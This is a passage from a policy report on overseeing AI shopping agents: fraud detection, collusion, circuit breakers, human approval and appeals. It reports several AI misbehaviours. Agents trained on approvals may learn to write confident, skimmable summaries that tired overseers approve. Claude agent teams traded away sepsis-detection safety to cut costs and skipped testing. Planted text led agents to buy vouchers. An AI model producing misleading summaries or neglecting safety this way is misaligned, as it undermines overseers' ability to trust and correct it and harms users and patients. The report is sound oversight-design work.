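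The paper describes the system before its public launch, which was due in the third quarter of 2026, so it contains no results. The design is also hard on victims, who can't identify the owner themselves and would have to persuade the authorities to start a trace over a $600 loss. A market could help them by paying small claims from the operator's deposit, without revealing the owner's name to anyone.

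### Why most alerts are false

Logs can also help prevent a loss if software checks them while the agent is still working. Hu and colleagues built monitors that estimate from an agent's steps so far whether it will fail at its task. On a web-browsing test, the risk of failure was 86% after an early return to the homepage, 51% after a search that didn't fit the task and 4% after a search that did. The two warning signs typically appeared about a quarter of the way through. But these monitors are designed to detect agents that get lost, so they might miss the error in Case 1, where the agent could search efficiently and buy the ticket without trouble but leave only forty minutes to change planes.

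Even a good detector raises many false alarms when bad purchases are rare. Suppose 0.5% of 1,000,000 purchases are bad, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 4,500 bad purchases and 19,900 legitimate ones.

| | Bad purchases | Good purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 4,500 | 19,900 | 24,400 |
| **Not flagged** | 500 | 975,100 | 975,600 |
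| **Total** | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,500 of the 24,400 alerts (18%) are right. There are 199 good purchases for every bad one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the good ones produces more alerts than the bad ones do. A flagged purchase still has an 18% chance of being bad, compared with 0.5% for all purchases. That justifies a closer look, but cancelling every flagged order would stop more than four good purchases for each bad one.

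The operator can set a stricter threshold, so that the detector flags a purchase only when there are stronger signs that it is bad. Suppose the detector then catches 70% of bad purchases and wrongly flags 0.2% of good ones. It would raise 5,490 alerts, 64% of them correct, but miss 1,500 bad purchases instead of 500.

Which setting is better depends on the size of the purchases. If a review costs $2 and always stops a bad purchase, the cost of reviews and missed purchases is:

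| Loss from each missed purchase | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $53,800 | **$25,980** |
| $218 | **$157,800** | $337,980 |

For groceries, the operator should accept more misses. For flights, the sensitive setting is better unless false alarms add costs beyond the review itself, for instance because fares rise while an order waits. If each false alarm adds more than about $10, the strict setting becomes cheaper for $218 purchases as well.

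Spending limits reduce the damage even if the detector doesn't improve. With a limit of $600 per purchase, the 500 bad purchases that the sensitive setting misses could cost up to $300,000. A limit of $100 would reduce that to $50,000, but users would then have to approve every flight.

The operator can also concentrate monitoring on riskier purchases. Suppose 50,000 of the million orders go to sellers with no track record, and 5% of these are bad. The sensitive setting would raise 3,200 alerts on these orders, and 70% of the alerts would be correct. But half of all bad purchases would be among the other orders, which would need cheaper safeguards, such as price limits.

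Delaying settlement, when the seller gets the money, leaves time for a second check. If that check confirms 90% of the bad purchases among the 24,400 alerts and clears 90% of the good ones, 6,040 alerts remain, and 67% of them are bad purchases. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both use the same model. A day's delay would help a lot in Case 4, because the network could stop the payment before the thief received it. Honest sellers would wait for their money too, so it makes sense to delay only payments to new sellers or for things that are easy to resell, such as vouchers.

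### Harms that no single log shows

Some harms come from many purchases that each look normal. One is tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without agreeing to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs too, and then they all gradually raised prices again. A log from one of these sellers would show only a program responding to its rivals.

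Similar agents may also make the same choice at the same time. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received a shared warning kept avoiding a road even though it was less crowded. Of 240 human participants, 129 had average journeys of under 60 minutes, but no agent did. The study attributes this to similar models combined with shared information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that chose between services. Results differed markedly depending on whether the members of a group were given different random numbers or the same one. In two of the models, the agents chose each service almost as often in one condition as in the other, so averaging individual choices would have hidden the difference.

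Paliskara and colleagues studied what happens when each user has a separate agent and the users' requests compete. They ran 77 scenarios with up to five models and compared teams of agents with a single coordinator acting for everyone. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 7% of the best possible result when they couldn't message each other and 30% when they could, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Agents in larger teams were also more passive. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

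The setting closest to shopping involved group food orders, restaurant reservations and trips. One user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order almost always received the request, but had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. A log for a group purchase should therefore record both when an agent sends a message and when the recipient reads it.

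When the researchers reran failed orders, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time if a rule blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% without the block. With better instructions, teams of agents also outperformed the coordinator at booking clinic appointments, so separate agents don't have to do worse. None of the four settings was a market with prices, but the study shows that testing agents one at a time can miss serious problems.

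One automated decision can also trigger another. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the flash crash. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the two federal market regulators, describes a program that was selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It sold at a rate equal to 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. Other automated traders bought these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This increased the volume, so the program sold faster, even though volume was a poor measure of how many people wanted to buy.

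Shopping agents could create a similar loop if they reserved scarce hotel rooms and other agents took the reservations as a sign of demand. But most consumer purchases are far slower than futures trading, and at the end of 2026 agents make too few of them to move prices much.

### Circuit breakers and incident reports

The 2010 fall ended after an automatic mechanism called a circuit breaker stopped trading on the futures exchange for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and prices began to recover. Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for markets of AI agents, with triggers such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents. The first response would be mild, such as higher fees or a limit on requests from particular agents, and a general pause would be the last resort. After a pause, the market would reopen once someone had identified the problem and, if necessary,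 contained it.

Different companies can see different signs of trouble, so no single one should run every safeguard:

| Sign | Possible cause | First response | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many agents suddenly pay the same unknown seller | Planted text, as in Case 4 | Hold payments to that seller | Card network |
| Complaints triple after an agent's update | A fault in the new version | Return to the old version | Provider, or the card network if the provider does nothing |
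| Reservations and cancellations rise sharply together | Agents reacting to one another | Limit requests, then pause new orders | Marketplace |
| Rival sellers' prices rise together while costs don't | Tacit collusion or shared pricing software | Investigate | Competition authority |

A pause should stop new orders but still allow refunds and cancellations, or users will be stuck with the purchases they most want to undo. Operators also need to watch for abuse, since a seller could send fake orders to get a rival's sales paused.

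Suspected collusion is a poor trigger for an automatic response. Airlines' prices may rise together because fuel costs more, and collusion is probably rare, so even an accurate detector could produce mostly false alarms. Even when agents are coordinating prices, parallel pricing without any agreement is usually legal in the United States and the EU. An authority might still ask a marketplace to change its design, for example by limiting how often sellers' agents can change their prices.

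Incident reports help with faults that affect several companies. If one provider finds that a hidden message makes its agent buy vouchers, others that use the same model need to know within hours. Tomašev and colleagues suggest shared databases of incidents and weaknesses, open only to vetted people and monitoring systems so that attackers can't learn from them. The AI Act's reporting duty is too narrow for this purpose because it applies only to serious incidents with high-risk systems, such as deaths or serious property damage. It wouldn't cover an agent that bought a thousand wrong tickets.

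Aviation offers a good model for reporting agents' faults and near misses. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American pilots and air traffic controllers, while the Federal Aviation Administration punishes violations. People who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Agent providers could similarly report to a body that neither sells agents nor fines their makers. Reporting a mistake should not protect a provider from users' refund claims, because providers could then avoid paying for mistakes by reporting them.

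## Deciding where people must approve, watch or intervene

Monitoring software can flag an order, but a person may still have to decide whether it goes ahead. Putting a person in charge, the usual answer to worries about AI agents, achieves little if that person sees the order too late, can't tell whether it is wrong or has no way to stop it.

### Four forms of oversight

People can set the rules before an agent starts, approve each purchase, watch the agent and stop it if necessary, or review its purchases afterwards. Jenkins and colleagues say any overseer needs enough information to understand the situation, the power to intervene, the authority to use that power, and a procedure to follow. A purchasing clerk may have a "reject" button but little authority to use it, because a manager complains about every delayed order.

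| Form | What the person must know | Time available | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Setting rules in advance** | What they want, and what could go wrong | As long as they like | To set limits that the agent can't change |
| **Approving each purchase** | The exact terms, and where they depart from the instruction or go beyond it | Seconds to hours, until the offer expires | To refuse, and so block the payment |
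| **Watching and stopping** | What the agent is doing now, and what normal behaviour looks like | Minutes at most | To halt the agent and cancel payments that have not settled |
| **Reviewing afterwards** | What the agent bought, what it rejected and what the mandate allowed | Days or weeks, until the right to a refund runs out | To return the purchase, claim the money and change the rules |

Watching makes little sense for a single shopper. In the invented log of Case 3, the agent took six minutes to find and pay for a flight, and a traveller who watched throughout could have used that time to book it themselves. Watching suits a provider or card network, which sees thousands of orders at once and can act on alerts. Reviewing afterwards suits purchases that the user can return, but in Case 3 the false refund promise came to light only in May, four months after the booking.

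### When an approval request is worth making

A request for approval costs the user time and prevents some losses. Let *c* be the cost of one review, *p* the share of purchases that are wrong, and *d* the share of wrong purchases that the reviewer catches. Asking pays when the loss from a mistake is greater than

*L* = *c* / (*p* × *d*).

Suppose a quick look at a phone screen costs $1 of the user's time and catches 70% of errors, and 0.5% of purchases are wrong. The threshold is $1 / (0.005 × 0.7), or about $286. This check is quicker than the $2 review in the earlier liability example, which caught 90% of errors.

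The $286 is the amount a mistake would cost, which may be more or less than the purchase price. An expensive purchase may not need approval if the user can get most of the money back, while a cheap one may need it if it is irreversible and leads to other costs.

| After a mistake, the user | Approval pays if the price is above |
|---|---|
| recovers 90% of the price | $2,857 |
| recovers half of the price | $571 |
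| recovers nothing | $286 |
| recovers nothing and has $200 in other costs | $86 |

The Lisbon traveller's rule was sensible by this test. Approving a non-refundable $600 fare prevents $2.10 in expected losses for $1 of effort. A fare that is fully refundable until the day before departure hardly needs approval, provided the traveller checks the ticket before then.

The threshold also depends on the error rate and the cost of a request. If 5% of purchases from unknown sellers are wrong, approval is worthwhile for those above $29. If fares rise by an average of $3 while the agent waits for an answer, a request costs $4 in all and the threshold for ordinary purchases goes up to $1,143.

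The calculation so far assumes that people review the hundredth request as carefully as the first. Suppose a household's agent makes 180 purchases of $30 and 20 purchases of $500 in a year, none of them refundable. Reviewing only the large ones costs $20 and prevents $35 in losses. Reviewing everything costs $200 and prevents about $54 if the household pays full attention, but only $23 if the number of requests wears people down until they catch just 30% of errors. In that case, the household would do ten times as many reviews and lose more money to errors than if it had reviewed only the large purchases.

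Providers have a reason to ask users for approval too often. Each approval gives the provider evidence to cite if the user wants a refund, and only the user spends time on it.

### How well people oversee machines

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when better information is available. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that usually warned them of problems. When the aid missed a problem, 59% of its users' responses were correct, compared with 97% for students without the aid.

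Experts catch more errors, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group was right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group was right 80% and 20% of the time. A plane ticket is far easier to check than a mammogram, so a 70% catch rate for shoppers isn't absurd, but it depends on the screen showing the relevant facts.

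Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. Doctors face a similar problem with hospital software that interrupts them with reminders and warnings. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians and found that they became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one during a patient's visit. Tired doctors dismiss the warnings, but a tired shopper would probably press "approve", because that is the quickest way to make the request go away.

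The best data on how people supervise agents come from programming. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 93% of the coding agent's permission requests. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users auto-approve all the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving actions to watching them, which may be reasonable for code because they can test and undo it. A shopper who made the same change would often notice a mistake only after the agent had spent the money.

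*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight needs. It builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared in the rare emergency when the machine fails. An agent's overseer must also follow a long plan, tool calls and intermediate results, which appear faster than anyone can read them. People cope by taking shortcuts. Some experienced programmers, for example, assume that an agent will follow its written plan.

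Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a provider treats approvals as a sign of success and trains its agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve.

Their paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment. They consider the objection that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts. The distinction is fair, but losing skill is a bigger danger for some users than for others. A factory buyer who stops comparing suppliers may forget how within a few years. Someone who books two flights a year had little skill to lose, and fatigue is the more likely problem for them.

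### Oversight as an excuse

A rule that requires human oversight can do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, so the policies legitimise faulty systems by giving a false sense of security. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the job and that evidence supports the proposed oversight. The public could then review the agency's case.

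The same objection applies to a shopping agent that gets one purchase in twenty wrong. Its provider could add an approval button and describe the agent as "under your control at all times". If users caught 70% of the errors, 1.5% of purchases would still go wrong, and the provider would have less reason to fix the agent.

The person who pressed the button may also get the blame, even if they had little control over what went wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. One of the paper's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots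 with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude had to take over at once. Many accounts blamed pilot error.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was plainly at fault, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to counter the boredom and complacency that the job produces.

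In an agentic market, the person most likely to be blamed for an agent's mistake is a clerk who approves hundreds of orders a day, or a traveller who approved a misleading summary. One safeguard would be to let an approval count against people only for facts that the screen showed clearly. A traveller who approved "Lisbon, 5 June, $590" accepted the city, the date and the price, but not a connecting flight that the screen never mentioned. This rule would also give the provider a reason to display unwelcome facts.

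### Moving oversight to where people have time

Baum and colleagues accept that requiring people to approve every step would defeat the purpose of having an agent. They propose anticipatory oversight, in which a person does most of the work before the agent acts and then learns from what it did. The person writes down the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the considerations it should weigh when no rule settles the matter, and the events that require it to hand the decision back.

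For a manufacturer's purchasing agent, these could be:

- **Purpose:** keep at least three weeks' supply of bolts at the lowest total cost.
- **Limits:** buy only from approved suppliers, and spend no more than $20,000 a week.
- **Considerations:** the factory should not come to depend on one supplier.
- **Events that return the decision to a person:** a price rise of more than 20%, or any new contract term.

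After a month, the purchasing manager looks for patterns in the agent's orders. The agent may have given 95% of them to one supplier, each time because that supplier was slightly cheaper. No single order was wrong, so a person approving them one by one would probably have missed the problem. Baum and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent has good reasons for every meeting it declines, but most of the people it turns away are students. The manager can then replace the vague consideration with a limit, such as a maximum share of 70% for any supplier.

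The method also helps establish who is responsible for a failure. The manager is responsible if they never wrote the rule or never read the monthly report. If the manager wrote a clear rule and the agent ignored it, the provider is responsible.

A company could still write the rules, file the reports and change nothing. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and admit that their method can't rule it out, although the records make it easier to detect. If nobody can make an agent's behaviour open to inspection, they recommend postponing its use. Their account is philosophical, and they did not test it on real overseers. The experiment by Shimizu and colleagues also showed that written rules have limited effect on their own, so ordinary software should enforce the limits that matter.

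Graduated oversight combines the four forms and gives the agent more freedom where mistakes are cheap:

| Purchase | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|
| Repeat groceries for $40 from a known shop | Spending limit in advance and a monthly summary |
| Refundable hotel room for $400 | Limits in advance and an immediate notice with a "cancel" button |
| Non-refundable fare for $600 | Approval before payment |
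| Voucher for $600 from an unknown seller | Blocked unless the user adds the seller to the permitted list |
| Machine parts for $40,000 | Approval by someone who gains nothing if the order goes through |

One user's good experience with an agent over a short period is poor evidence for raising its limits. An agent that gets 1% of purchases wrong has a 61% chance of making 50 purchases in a row without a mistake. The provider's test results across all users are a much better basis for raising limits. After a model update, the agent should return to the stricter limits until it passes the tests again.

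Where approval remains necessary, Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. For example, the agent could ask the traveller for a minimum connection time before it shows any flights, which would have prevented Case 1. They also suggest grouping related actions for a single review, and having software check whatever needs no judgment so that people can focus on the rest. Users may dislike some of these measures, as Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people tend to prefer systems that let them rely too much on the machine.

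### Putting one agent in charge of safety

A user may deal with several agents. One might search for flights, another negotiate and a third pay, and each could leave checking the whole purchase to the others. In Case 1, the search agent would have the connection time and the payment agent would have the price, but neither would check whether a passenger could catch the second flight.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer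 agents.

To save money, the teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

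Another model analyzed the transcripts to find out why the teams did worse. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to try to fix a danger to patients when they found one. Some treated the danger as someone else's responsibility. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task, but much less of it in the news task.

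Several plausible remedies did little. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change anyone's code, increased the sepsis detection rate by about 26 percentage points on average. Adding a written statement of the safety requirements raised the gain to 32 points and was the most reliable approach across models. The safety lead alone had uneven results with two of the five models.

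The study covers only Claude models and does not involve buying anything, but the remedy is easy to copy. A provider that uses several agents for one purchase could give one of them the complete mandate, have it check the final order against that mandate before payment, and let it block the payment. This agent would not replace human oversight, because it can also make mistakes and can't be held accountable to the user for them.

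### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

Europe's main rule on human oversight applies only to high-risk AI systems. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
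- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output; and
- stop the system safely.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect six days earlier and postponed them along with the record-keeping duties, as the National Law Review explains. For the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, they now start on 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament.

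Annex III covers credit checks on people but not ordinary shopping. A poor credit score can shut someone out of housing, electricity or telecommunications, while a badly chosen flight rarely has such serious effects. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* points out that the duties apply only to the listed uses, not to everything connected with essential services. The European Commission's examples exclude software that classifies customers for personalised offers, as long as it plays no part in judging their credit.

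A single checkout can involve both high-risk systems and others. A shop's agent probably counts as high-risk if it decides whether a customer is reliable enough to pay in instalments. Software that screens the same order for financial fraud falls under an exception in Annex III. The annex does not list agents that recommend products. It also leaves out agents that assess a company's credit, because its credit rule covers only natural persons.

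General-purpose assistants may also come under the rule because of how their providers present them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system presented as suitable for almost anything as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind courts, but a provider whose agent can both shop and assess loan applicants should decide which of these uses it is selling the agent for.

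Even where Article 14 applies, it may do little about automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the law focuses on providers' duties and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A warning about over-reliance does not help a clerk who has fourteen seconds per order. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A market operator that borrows the article's list of overseer abilities should add a test with such a minimum.

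### Signs that oversight is nominal

A reviewer who approves almost every purchase may be inattentive, or the agent may rarely make mistakes. If 0.5% of purchases are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of all purchases, one who catches 70% of the errors approves 99.65%, and one who never reads the screen approves 100%. Over a few hundred orders, these reviewers are hard to tell apart by their approval rates.

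Planted errors are more informative. If a company adds 20 wrong orders to a clerk's queue, with the payments disabled, a clerk who catches 70% of errors will find about 14. One who finds three is approving most orders without checking them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such tests, along with tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with the agent. They also warn that this is surveillance of workers, and that people may change their behavior just to score well, as when a clerk judged on review time waits before pressing "approve".

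| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve nearly everything | The agent is rarely wrong | Plant errors and count how many they catch |
| Decisions take a few seconds | The orders are simple repeats | See whether complicated orders take longer |
| Reviewers stop opening the fare rules or asking questions | The screen already shows what they need | See whether they look further when more money is at stake |
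| Nobody ever stops the agent | Nothing serious has gone wrong | Run a drill, and time how long it takes to halt a payment |
| The same person approves orders and has a target for completing them | The target leaves enough time for checks | Compare refusals before and after removing the target |

A company can sometimes calculate, before any testing, that its human oversight is only nominal. A clerk who must approve 2,000 orders in an eight-hour day has about fourteen seconds for each, with no breaks. If checking an order properly takes a minute, the company needs at least four more clerks, or an agent that submits far fewer orders for approval.

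## Designing an appeal that corrects mistakes

Even careful reviewers miss some bad purchases, and the money is often gone by the time anyone notices. An appeal lets someone affected by an agent's action have it reviewed and, if it was wrong, reversed or compensated for. People other than the user may also need to appeal.

| Who appeals | Typical complaint | Against whom | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
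| **The user** | The agent bought a fare that the mandate ruled out | The agent provider | The money back |
| **A customer** | A seller's agent refused a sale or charged too much | The deployer | The sale, or the difference in price |
| **A seller** | Buyers' agents never consider its offers | The agent provider, or the firm whose purchasing agent it is | A fair chance in future |
| **An agent operator** | A marketplace or card network has blocked its agent | The marketplace or network | Access |

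The seller usually has the weakest claim to an appeal. A traveller may avoid an airline for any reason, and so may the traveller's agent. But suppose a fault makes a popular agent misread one small hotel's prices and skip it for every user. The users will find rooms elsewhere and won't complain, so only the hotel has a reason to report the fault.

An operator barred from a market immediately loses all its business there, as Meta did when Amazon began blocking Muse. But a market must be able to shut out a dangerous agent within minutes, so the appeal will normally come after the ban.

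### Notice, standing and time limits

Kaminski and Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that Americans should have a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to rules on how companies build and test their systems. They compare existing rights by how precisely the law sets out the procedure and whether it defines what counts as a wrong decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets people contest some automated decisions but leaves most of the procedure to companies. American law on credit-card billing errors sets deadlines for both sides and lists the errors a customer can dispute.

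Precise rules seem better for shopping, because a provider that designs its own appeal has an interest in making it slow, and the mandate already defines a wrong purchase. But a strict definition excludes Case 1, in which the agent obeyed every limit and still booked an impractical connection. An appeal could cover such cases under a looser test, such as whether a competent travel agent would have booked the ticket without asking.

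People can't appeal against a purchase they don't know about. The Portuguese consumer group DECO complains in its *Position Paper DFA* (2025) that consumers too often don't realise a chatbot or virtual assistant has formed a contract for them. Prompt notice can also make an appeal unnecessary. For flights booked at least a week before departure, American rules require airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to let customers cancel within 24 hours for a full refund. A traveller who learns of the forbidden fare in Case 2 the same evening may therefore get the $600 back from the airline.

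Too many notices cause the same fatigue as too many approval requests, so grocery purchases can go in a monthly summary. A notice should show the term most likely to matter, such as "non-refundable", next to what the user asked for.

Standing means the right to bring an appeal. Giving more parties standing uncovers more faults, but it also lets a seller use appeals to harass a rival's supplier or a provider it dislikes. Users, customers and barred operators should always have standing. The rules could require a seller to show a pattern first, for example by running fifty searches in which its hotel met every condition but never appeared. Consumer groups should be able to appeal over a fault that affects many users, since a single user may not know how common it is.

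Short time limits on appeals let sellers close their accounts and resell what they get back. But for travel, a limit that starts at the purchase can expire before anyone could find the mistake. In Case 3, the traveller booked on 1 January and learned of the false refund promise on 3 May. A 60-day limit from the purchase would have ended in early March, while one that started when the traveller returned on 12 June would have ended on 11 August. An outer limit of, say, two years from the purchase would protect companies from very old claims.

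### Records, proof and the choice of judge

A provider could automatically attach the user's log entries to the complaint, which is hard to argue without them. Disclosure is riskier when a barred operator appeals, because a thief who learns exactly which signals triggered a card network's ban can design the next agent to avoid them. The network could show the full evidence to an independent reviewer and give the operator a summary specific enough to answer, such as "40 of your agent's orders on 3 March used stolen cards".

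The burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing. Suppose 100 complaints lack an adequate record and 70 of them are justified. If users must prove their case, the 70 with good claims get nothing, but if the provider must disprove the claims, it pays 30 that it doesn't owe. Putting the burden on the provider leads to fewer mistakes here, but it would be unfair if most such complaints were false, or if the user had deleted their instruction to the agent. DECO wants the rules on proof changed in consumers' favour.

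The provider can decide an appeal fastest, because it has the records and can issue a refund within minutes, but it is judging its own mistake. Although an outside body is more independent, it has to collect the evidence and charge somebody for its time. It makes sense to let the provider decide first, with a deadline of perhaps ten days, and to decide in the user's favor if it hasn't responded by then.

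Whether a person should decide an appeal depends on the complaint. Software can reliably check whether a $640 fare exceeded a $600 limit, so that check doesn't need a person. A person is more useful for judging whether a forty-minute connection was reasonable, provided they have time to think and the authority to overrule the system.

### Suspension, remedies, costs and a second review

Stopping the action during the appeal protects users best when the money hasn't yet reached the seller. Freezing the $600 for the voucher in Case 4 makes an honest seller wait a few days, and may be the only chance of recovering the money from a dishonest one. Freezing a flight booking is worse for both sides, because the airline can't resell the seat and the traveller still needs a way to reach Lisbon. An operator's ban should normally stay in place during a short review, perhaps with an exception for small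 orders from existing users.

A traveller who appeals an AI agent's ticket purchase may still have to use the ticket. Under the law of agency, taking the flight can count as approving the purchase, so an appeal rule should let people use a purchase to limit their losses without giving up their claim.

A full refund is the simplest remedy, but it can give the user too much. Suppose the agent in Case 2 bought a non-refundable ticket for $520 instead of a refundable one for $590. If the traveller still wants to go, they have lost only the option to cancel for a refund. The provider could restore that option by promising to pay the $520 if the traveller cancels. If the chance of cancellation is 10%, the promise costs the provider $52 on average. A customer overcharged by a seller's agent needs the difference in price refunded. An excluded hotel mostly needs the provider to repair the fault, because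 nobody can tell which guests would have booked.

Fees discourage false claims, but they discourage small honest claims even more. A customer with a 50% chance of recovering $30 for a grocery order can expect to gain $15 on average, so a nonrefundable $15 fee would make the claim pointless. Charging the company for each case avoids this problem, but if a case costs the company more than the disputed purchase, it will pay even bad claims to avoid a hearing. Fees on companies should therefore stay well below the value of a typical claim, which is possible only if the procedure is very cheap to run.

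A second review corrects some wrong decisions and keeps decisions consistent. If it costs $50 and halves a 10% error rate, it moves an average of $10.90 to the right person on a $218 claim and $250 on a $5,000 claim. On those figures, it is worth having only for claims above $1,000, although a smaller claim that raises a new question might also justify a review.

Publishing appeal results lets buyers compare providers and helps regulators find recurring faults. But a provider that makes complaining easy will receive more complaints and may look worse than one that hides its complaint form. Publishing only the share of appeals that users win is also misleading, since a provider can lower it by paying every valid claim before a formal appeal begins. Error rates from random checks of purchases would be a fairer measure, published alongside the number of appeals and how long they took.

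### How existing systems perform

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has created the largest experiment in appeals. Article 20 gives users at least six months to contest, free of charge, a platform's decision to remove their content or suspend their account. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these appeals, and the platform may not leave them to software alone. Article 21 lets users go to an independent body certified by a national authority. The body must normally decide within 90 days, and the user pays little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. The decision doesn't bind the platform, and small platforms are exempt from both articles.

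According to European Commission figures from February 2026, users had contested about 165 million decisions through platforms' own appeals since 2024, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed. The periods and platforms differ, but clearly only a tiny fraction of disputes go to an outside body. People with strong cases are more likely to persist, so the 52% doesn't mean that platforms are wrong half the time. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, has often decided for users because the platform didn't send it the disputed content.

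These articles help a seller when a marketplace removes their listing, but they don't cover a buyer with the wrong ticket. If a shop blocks an agent, the agent's operator may not count as a user of the platform.

Marketplaces handle ordinary purchase disputes faster. Colin Rule, who ran dispute resolution at eBay and PayPal, has said that eBay handles about 60 million disputes a year and that software settles around 90% of them without staff. The system first helps the buyer and seller negotiate, using questions about a short list of problems such as "item not received". Because eBay can take money back from sellers, its decisions take effect immediately.

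In *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* (2012), Rule compared what several hundred thousand users bought before and after their first dispute. Most bought more afterwards, including those who had lost, but buyers whose dispute took more than six weeks did not. People who file disputes may differ from other shoppers, so the comparison doesn't prove that the process made them buy more. Still, a provider that delays every appeal is probably losing customers.

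An ombudsman is an independent official or body that investigates complaints about companies, usually for free. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service received more than 305,000 complaints in the year to March 2025 and upheld roughly a third of those it decided. Its decision binds the company if the consumer accepts it, but a consumer who disagrees can still sue. The service charged companies £650 for most cases in 2025, which is more than the Lisbon fare. The traveller could use it to complain about a British bank that refused a refund, but generally not about an agent provider, because it covers only financial businesses.

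The EU's online dispute platform failed. It passed complaints about internet purchases to approved dispute bodies, but only if the trader agreed, and most traders ignored the request. About 200 cases a year reached an outcome across the EU, which closed the platform in July 2025. Accepting appeals therefore has to be a condition of taking part in agentic markets, for example under a card network's registration rules.

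| Model | Who decides | Does the decision bind the company? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
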